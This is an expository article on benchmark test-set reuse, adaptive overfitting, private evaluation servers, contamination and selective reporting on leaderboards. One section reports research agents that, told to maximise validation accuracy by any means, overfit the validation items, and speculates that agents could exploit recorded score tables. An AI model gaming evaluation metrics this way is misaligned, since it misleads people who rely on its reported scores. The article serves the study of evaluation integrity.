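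"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested existing models on newly collected images. Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Later models tended to lose less than earlier ones, though they should have lost more if their gains came from overfitting. Each extra point on the old images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images, and the rankings hardly changed.

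A slope above 1 doesn't mean that the later models were unusually robust. A model at 98% has only two points of errors, so harder images cannot cost it as much as they cost a model at 86%. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model in which accuracy is the share of a normal curve that lies below a model's skill level. On that scale, 84% is one standard deviation above the middle and 98% is about two, and harder images lower every model by the same distance. Their published accuracies convert as follows:

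| Benchmark | Model | Old images | New images | Drop in points | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best neural network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | Best neural network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

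On CIFAR-10, harder images alone explain the pattern. On ImageNet, the best model fell further than AlexNet, by the equivalent of about one point of accuracy. Mild overfitting, chance, or a flaw in the simple model could explain the difference.

Small choices in collecting the images had much larger effects. For ImageNet, paid workers selected the candidate photographs that showed a given object. When Recht and colleagues kept photographs that 73% of workers had selected on average, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old images. When they kept the most popular photographs, which 93% of workers had selected on average, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old images.

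If reuse had inflated every model's score by the same three points, the experiment's result would have looked the same as if the new images were slightly harder. To detect the inflation, somebody would have had to split the original images at random and keep one part secret.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions come close to that design. The site normally splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout the competition, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Both parts are equally hard on average, so overfitting to the public part should raise the public score above the private one.

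Also in 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It looked most closely at 34 that used plain accuracy. In the four largest of these, with 5,859 to 35,247 submissions, public and private scores rose together. Among the top tenth of submissions, the two scores differed by about one point at most, and not always in the direction that overfitting would produce. In a speech recognition contest with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items, the leading submissions tended to do slightly better on the private part. By comparison, a majority vote of that many random guessers could have reached about 99% on 3,171 two-choice items.

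In five of the 34 competitions, the average public score exceeded the private one by more than two points. Each of the five had a very small test set or a split that wasn't random. In one, all the data were brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, far more than many language model benchmarks have.

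A stricter test found possible signs of overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce a gap at least as large as the one they saw. Surprisingly large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions, and least common among each team's first submission, which is the pattern mild overfitting would produce. However, the calculation treats submissions as unrelated, and many probably used the same software libraries and made the same errors.

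Individual competitions show both outcomes:

- In the photo-rating contest that Blum and Hardt replayed, the 50 leading submissions had slightly higher losses on the public items than on the private ones, the reverse of overfitting.
- In a contest to detect Higgs bosons, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team's public results had a sharp peak that was missing from its private results, and it fell from first place to eighth.
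- On a leaderboard for text search, *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the top system on 5,793 public queries had an expected rank of third or fourth on private ones. There were only 45 private queries, so this says little about overfitting.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots more competitions with large gaps between public and private scores, but a non-random split can also cause such gaps. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, compares the agents' scores with the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

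Kaggle may also understate how much reuse distorts scores on other benchmarks. Its competitors win nothing for a high public score, so they have good reason to distrust it. But companies that announce benchmark results usually quote their scores on the reused items.

### Choosing settings on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues measured what a developer gains by tuning directly on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks, using eight model architectures for each benchmark and 30 runs for each architecture. A run had three steps:

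1. Split the data afresh into training, validation and test items.
2. Train the architecture with 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the random seed.
3. Find the combination that does best on the validation items and the one that does best on the test items, and compare their test scores.

| Benchmark | Test items (approximate) | Average gain from tuning on the test set, by architecture | Runs with no gain |
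|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48% |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 points | 20% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 13% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 41% |
| RTE (logical entailment) | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 points | 26% |

The gains were generally larger on smaller test sets, where chance affects scores more. Many runs showed no gain because the same settings often scored best on both the validation and test items. The gains disappeared on fresh data. On the 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from Recht and colleagues, the settings chosen on validation items averaged 86.16% and those chosen on test items averaged 86.12%.

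When every model was tuned on the test set, the rankings barely changed. Three benchmarks kept the same order, and one pair of adjacent models swapped places on each of the other two. Rankings are less reliable when only some models are tuned on the test set. On MRPC, the best model scored 86.2% and the runner-up 86.0% when neither was tuned on the test set, but tuning on it would have raised the runner-up to 87.1% and put it first.

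These figures measure selection in a single search, not years of searching by many groups that respond to earlier scores. One repeat with 100 combinations and larger test sets gave similar results.

### Research agents and very short prompts

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus eight machine learning tasks, including image classification, income prediction and training a small language model. In each round, an agent edited the training code, trained a model, received the model's score on hidden validation items, and used that score to decide what to try next. Some runs lasted several hundred rounds. On all eight tasks, scores on the validation items stayed close to scores on separate held-out items.

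Bertran and colleagues suspected that the successful strategies could be described in a few words, too few to hold much information about particular validation items. They tested this in two ways.

In the first test, another agent summarised the best strategy so far in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent then had to rebuild the model from this summary and the training data. The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original validation score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. With an empty summary, fresh agents did only about as well as the original agent's first attempt. One strategy for the language model had about 30 unusual choices, yet a 16-token summary was still enough to rebuild the model, while an eight-token summary was not.

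In the second test, the agent learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, a one-bit version of the Ladder. On all eight tasks, it did as well as the agents that saw exact scores, or slightly better.

The counting argument for the original Ladder also gives this version a guarantee. With at most T submissions, the first of which always counts as an improvement, the j-th improvement can arise from at most

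N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

different histories, where C counts the ways to choose the rounds in which the other improvements occur. The margin is then

√( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n) ),

where δ_j is the share of the permitted failure probability set aside for that improvement. For 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation items, the 95% margin grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. On the five classification tasks, a sharper formula gave margins between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The actual gaps between validation and held-out scores were at most 1.9 points.

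The evidence from the short summaries is weaker than it looks. For a model with 94% accuracy, "within 5%" allows a loss of 4.7 points, more than many leaderboard gaps. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token summary can also encode about 530 yes-or-no decisions, such as which of 530 known guessers a fresh agent should reverse. On 5,000 two-choice items, the majority vote of the guessers after those reversals would score ten points above its true accuracy. The published summaries are ordinary lists of model sizes and learning rates, so nothing like this happened, but the 32-token limit alone would not have prevented it.

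Bertran and colleagues also checked whether their test could catch overfitting. They gave agents the validation items and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries matched none of these 38 results and failed to match six of the other 64. But because the agents had trained on the validation items, which is contamination, the check doesn't show whether short summaries would expose overfitting that came from scores alone.

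For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the validation and held-out items were random halves of the standard test sets, which researchers have used for years. If the well-known training recipes Claude learned already overfit those test sets, scores on both halves would be inflated equally and no gap would appear. Bertran and colleagues recommend repeating the work on data collected after the model's training ended.

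### Why ordinary development overfits so little

Test-set reuse may distort scores less when different models make many of the same mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that an average pair was either both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. When models share mistakes, a lucky set of items raises all their scores together, so selecting the highest scorer adds less upward bias.

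At the classifiers' average accuracy of about 76%, this similarity reduces the difference expected by chance between two models' scores by a little over a third. It reduces the gain from picking the best of 100 similar models by about the same proportion. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to score about 257,000 fixed models to within one point, and that accounting for similarity raises this number about fourfold. That increase can't explain why tens of thousands of adaptive submissions distorted scores so little. Their theorem for adaptive submissions requires far more similarity. In one example with 10,000 submissions and an error of five points, every model a developer might submit must agree on about 99.99% of items with at least one model from a limited list.

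An attack is also harder when each question has many possible answers. A random guess on ImageNet has a one in a thousand chance of being right, so a score reveals little about the correct label of any one image. Feldman and colleagues proved their limits on overfitting for an attacker who knows nothing about the labels at the start, and *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how much overfitting is possible in that setting. But a developer with a good model can rule out most of the wrong labels before the first submission, which removes much of the protection. The number of possible answers also can't be the main explanation on Kaggle, because contests with only two answers, such as telling cats from dogs, showed little overfitting too.

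Developers may also make poor use of what they learn. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt model an analyst's knowledge as a system that changes with each new answer, and they prove better guarantees when old answers lose their influence. In the example with 1,000 items, an attacker who remembered only the last ten of the 100 guessers would score 53% instead of 60%. The theory also covers various settings of gradient descent, a standard training method that adjusts a model step by step. It is harder to confirm for people because nobody has measured how quickly a research group forgets old benchmark results.

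The short summaries build on a 2021 proposal by Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang to estimate overfitting from the length of a model's description. They imagine explaining the model to an expert who knows the field but has seen nothing that could have leaked from the test set. Few different models can be explained briefly, so if the explanation is short, Hoeffding's inequality can cover them all. Such an expert is hard to find. A modern language model has read papers whose methods succeeded on that test set, so a short prompt to it may omit information the test set had already supplied.

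The one-bit experiment fits another explanation, that developers respond mainly to clear improvements. The agents found equally good models without exact scores, so most of the useful feedback seems to have been coarse. This is less reassuring for benchmarks with many separate scores, because Allouah and Duchi show that a new model can be the best on them in many different ways.

### Thousands of automated submissions

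Agents that submit thousands of models could weaken some of these protections more than others. The models may even become more similar if many agents run on the same language model and try the same standard recipes. But an agent can also combine its earlier models, and a program that picks between two models' answers has at most two options per question, however many answers the question allows.

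Forgetting old scores is the least dependable protection, because the agents in the 2026 experiments recorded every score in a table and wrote notes on each round. An agent with such a table could analyse thousands of old results at once, and a majority vote takes only a few lines of code. Bertran and colleagues didn't see their agents do this, but in the main experiments the agents had been told to try a range of approaches and choose between them by the metric. The agents told to win at all costs also had access to the validation items, so the experiments don't show what agents given that instruction would do with scores alone.

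An organiser can enforce restricted feedback or short descriptions, but the guarantees weaken as submissions accumulate. With 10,000 submissions and 5,000 items, the one-bit Ladder's margin is 12 points at the twentieth improvement if the organiser allows 20 improvements, and 24 points at the hundredth if it allows 100. Small false improvements can become a problem much sooner, as they did under ordinary acceptance rules in Sun and colleagues' 200-round experiments.

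## Which distortions would a private evaluation server leave in place?

The guarantees for private scores assume that developers learn about the test items only from what the server publishes. This requires an evaluator to run the benchmark under strict rules. Even then, developers can train on leaked items, test many variants and publish the luckiest, or change the test setup. Some of these practices have moved scores by far more than the point or two typical of adaptive overfitting.

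### Rules for the server

An evaluator who wanted the guarantee would have to do the following:

- Hide the items and their answers from developers, sponsors and the public.
- Release results only through the private mechanism. Telling a developer that its model "struggled with the geometry questions" is also a release.
- Give no results for single items, even to the developer whose model answered them.
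- Charge every score to one privacy budget that all developers share.
- Allow each developer only one account.
- Retire the whole test set when the budget runs out, and continue with fresh items.

The shared budget is easy to get wrong. Suppose ten developers each make ten submissions to a benchmark of 1,000 items, and the evaluator chooses the noise as if each developer were alone. The best noise for ten submissions has a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points and limits the expected bias to 4.0 points. But if all 100 scores appear on a public leaderboard, every developer can learn from all of them, and the limit rises to 12.6 points. Separate budgets would be enough only if developers never saw each other's scores, which is impossible with a public leaderboard.

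If each account has its own budget, a developer who opens ten accounts gets ten budgets. If all accounts share one budget, extra accounts can't weaken the guarantee, but a developer can use them to use up submissions that others are waiting for.

Noise can also misorder models with close scores. The table gives the probability that the worse of two models ranks higher when each score gets its own Gaussian noise, ignoring sampling error.

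| Difference between exact scores | Noise of 1 point | Noise of 2.7 points | Noise of 7.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24% | 40% | 46% |
| 2 points | 8% | 30% | 42% |
| 5 points | under 0.1% | 10% | 31% |
| 10 points | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 16% |

The last column uses the best noise level for 100 submissions on 1,000 items. With that much noise, a one-point lead is almost no evidence that one model is better than another. If ten equally good models entered, the one in first place would appear about 11 points better than it is. The evaluator can at least publish the size of the noise, without weakening privacy, and call two models tied unless their scores differ by about 20 points.

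The evaluator must add even more noise when items are related. Coding benchmarks often take several tasks from one code repository, and a model whose training covered that repository well may solve all of them. Suppose 500 tasks come from 50 repositories, ten from each. Replacing one repository's tasks can change the score by two points, compared with 0.2 points for replacing a single task, so the evaluator has to treat the benchmark as having 50 items. For ten submissions, the typical error with noise then rises from 11 points to 36. Giving each submission five repositories of its own would lower the typical error to at most 22 points.

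Repositories of unequal size are harder to handle. If one repository supplied 200 of the 500 tasks, it could move the score by 40 points. The evaluator could average within each repository and then weight all repositories equally, but the score would measure something slightly different. The actual error will be smaller than these figures if the tasks in a repository are mostly unrelated, but the evaluator can't assume that when setting the noise.

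### Prompts on the developer's servers

Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so an evaluator has to send each prompt to the company whose model is being tested. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with school exams, because a student forgets most of the questions but a company can log them all.

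Adding noise to the score doesn't prevent this. Suppose a model solves 80% of 1,000 hidden items, and its developer keeps the prompts, pays experts to answer 100 of them and trains on the answers. The model previously got about 20 of those 100 wrong, so its score can rise by two points without any gain on fresh items. With answers to all 1,000, it could reach 100%. The transfer theorem doesn't cover a model trained this way.

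A notice for a discussion at the machine learning conference ICLR argues that private-only benchmarks make contamination "impossible by design", since a model can't train on a test it has never seen. But if the model runs on its developer's servers, the first evaluation sends the test questions to the developer, who could then train on them.

ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, calls the puzzle set it uses to test commercial models "semi-private". Its testing policy requires every provider to agree not to keep any of the data, and it turns off web search during tests so that a model can't leak the puzzles in its queries. It still expects some leakage over time, and it releases a new version roughly once a year.

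Such agreements depend on the provider. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic decided to keep business customers' data for 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and other models at least as capable, to manage malicious activity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize then declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 and said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. ARC Prize had no way to check what happened to the questions after sending them, though there is no sign that Anthropic wanted them.

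A more reliable solution is to run the model where the test items are kept. In its tests of face recognition software, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs every vendor's algorithm on data that the vendors never see. Truong and colleagues write that NIST often keeps those data secret even after a test ends. ARC Prize's competition also has a fully private set, which only a few trusted parties can access. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning programs were open source and could run offline. The best scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

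Companies that sell access to their models would have to trust the evaluator with the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The evaluator would also have to stop the submitted program from sending the benchmark items elsewhere. ARC Prize audits the code of outside submissions for this reason, though it lets them use rented computers and commercial models.

### Test items in the training data

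If a benchmark is public, a developer can train on its test set without intercepting anything. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained language models on the published test sets of HELM Lite. The models had between 23 million and 220 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

A 69-million-parameter version of BART, trained only on the test questions of MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, scored 89.7% on them. The best real model on the leaderboard in May 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.9%. The small model scored below 3% on the nine other HELM Lite tests.

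Hasan and colleagues then trained the same model on nine of the ten tests:

| Test | Best model on the leaderboard | Small BART model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| Legal reasoning (LegalBench) | 75.7% | 99.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Translation (WMT) | 26.2% | 73.8% |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA), not in training | 97.2% | 0% |

The paper's text gives the small model's score on the unseen test as 6.8%, but its table gives 0%. Both figures are well below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-choice questions, so the model probably wasn't producing answers in the right form. It had memorised the other tests and could do nothing else. Noise would have changed its scores on the memorised tests by a few points, leaving most of them above those of much more capable models.

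This was an intentional worst case, and it doesn't show how often developers train on test items or how much they gain when they do so by accident. Truong and colleagues cite a more natural example. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. If both sets were equally hard for it, all ten successes would fall among the older problems only about once in 185,000 tries. Memorisation is the more obvious explanation, though the recent problems may have been harder.

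Developers can also train for a benchmark whose items stay hidden, because the format is usually public. Anthropic built Claude Opus 5 after the release of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, and the model scored far higher on it than its predecessors. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that Anthropic used the actual ones. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with two other models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

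Such a score is still valid if Opus 5 would do equally well on fresh ARC-AGI-3 games. Treating it as a measure of general reasoning is a mistake that no amount of added noise will correct.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from two million comparisons on Chatbot Arena. They found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model before a release. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate image leaderboard, and Google tested ten. The companies didn't have to disclose the other variants or their scores.

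Singh and colleagues also tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

LMArena, which operates the Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the ratings of the two identical models had overlapping confidence intervals. It also said that its policy, published in March 2024, lets any provider test variants before release. By its own analysis, picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes raises a rating by only about 11 points, and the effect fades as new votes come in.

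LMArena is right that the 17-point difference between the identical models could easily be chance, since their 95% margins were about 21 points each. But with margins that wide, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. LMArena's figure is lower partly because it assumes enough votes for more precise ratings. The 38-point difference between the two versions of the larger model is harder to attribute to chance, and some of it probably reflects a real difference in how much users liked them.

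Choosing a variant that users really prefer isn't a statistical error if the company releases it, but luck in the winning score creates bias. If a provider had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. If the 3,000 earlier votes still count at that point, about 60% of the bias remains, or roughly seven of LMArena's 11 points.

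Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagreed even more over simulations. In their summary, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but in their main text they report about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects that the size of the gain depends on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily, so neither number is much evidence about the real Arena. In its first public reply, LMArena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison replied that this did not address the main point, that companies could try dozens of models and quietly drop all but the one they released.

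A private server could make selective reporting worse. If a developer submitted 27 copies of one model and the noise was 7.1 points, the noise alone would make the best score about 14 points too high. The evaluator could score the chosen model once more with fresh noise and publish only that result, which would require one more release. It could also publish every score permanently and cap the number of variants a company may test at the same time, as Singh and colleagues recommend for the Arena.

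Private testing also gives companies more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Even if it doesn't, the experiment shows a benefit from training on prompts like those in the test, which differential privacy does not prevent.

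### The test setup

The software around a model can affect its score more than all the noise discussed so far. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares this kind of setup with the standard one for an earlier model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. On the same semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. Its scores in the standard setup ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort the tester selected.

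OpenAI had already complained about the standard setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes the effect of the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the features turned on.

Both scores are valid. The standard score compares models under identical conditions, and the adapted score measures how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. A private server could estimate both accurately, but a company could still mislead readers by comparing one model's adapted score with a rival's standard score. ARC Prize now reports the two separately.

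### The remedies in use

Evaluators already use several of these protections, usually in combination:

| Remedy | Adaptive overfitting | Training on test items | Selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and a shared budget | limits it, with enough items | no help | no help |
| Public and private items | limits it if the evaluator rarely scores the private part | helps while the private items stay secret | no help |
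| Fresh items | removes what has built up | helps until the new items leak | no help |
| Evaluator's own machines | no help | protects hidden items | no help |
| Publishing every score | no help | no help | prevents it |

Splitting a benchmark into public and private items can also help detect leaks. ARC Prize tracks the gap between scores on its public and semi-private puzzles, because a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked. This works less well for strong models, because once a model solves nearly all the puzzles in both sets, the gap has to shrink whether or not anything has leaked.

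Fresh items can be expensive. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people attempted each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) introduces ArxivRollBench, which keeps costs down by generating questions from six months of new research papers. Models put passages in order, fill gaps or predict what comes next. But the papers are public, so each edition is fresh only for models whose training ended before the papers appeared.

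Scores on a new set also can't be compared directly with old scores, since the new items may be harder or easier. To make them comparable, the evaluator has to score some older models again, which uses part of the new set's budget. If a set of 1,000 items supports 40 submissions at a typical error of ten points, scoring ten older models would use a quarter of them.

Truong and colleagues recommend hiding a benchmark's content, including its scoring thresholds, and publishing its design. The College Board does roughly this with the SAT, the American college admission test. It keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. A differentially private server could be more open than Truong and colleagues recommend, because its guarantee holds even if everyone knows the algorithm and the size of the noise. Only the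 items and the random draws have to stay secret.

Keeping a benchmark private requires trust in the evaluator. Truong and colleagues point to Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and also sells training data to AI developers. Adding noise to the scores would make favouritism harder to detect, because outsiders couldn't tell three points added for a client from random noise. An evaluator could reduce suspicion by setting its random numbers in advance and letting an independent auditor check them.

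No public benchmark appears to release its scores through differential privacy. The Frontier Ladder of Allouah and Duchi is still only a proposal. ARC Prize's practice is fairly close to the restricted leaderboards described earlier, but it has no formal guarantee. In its 2025 competition, the live leaderboard showed scores on semi-private puzzles, and ARC Prize scored the entries on the fully private set only once, after the deadline. Under its policy, companies should also not expect repeated tests while they improve a model, which informally limits submissions.

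For outside submissions, ARC Prize has a rule that resembles Thresholdout. It accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 score only if the public and semi-private results are within three points of each other. Thresholdout would also add noise to that threshold and count failures against a budget, but neither step appears in the policy. Three points is a narrow range for a semi-private set of 120 puzzles. If the puzzles were a random draw, a model near 50% that had not overfit the public set would fall outside the range about half the time. ARC Prize has matched the difficulty of the two sets, which should make such failures rarer.
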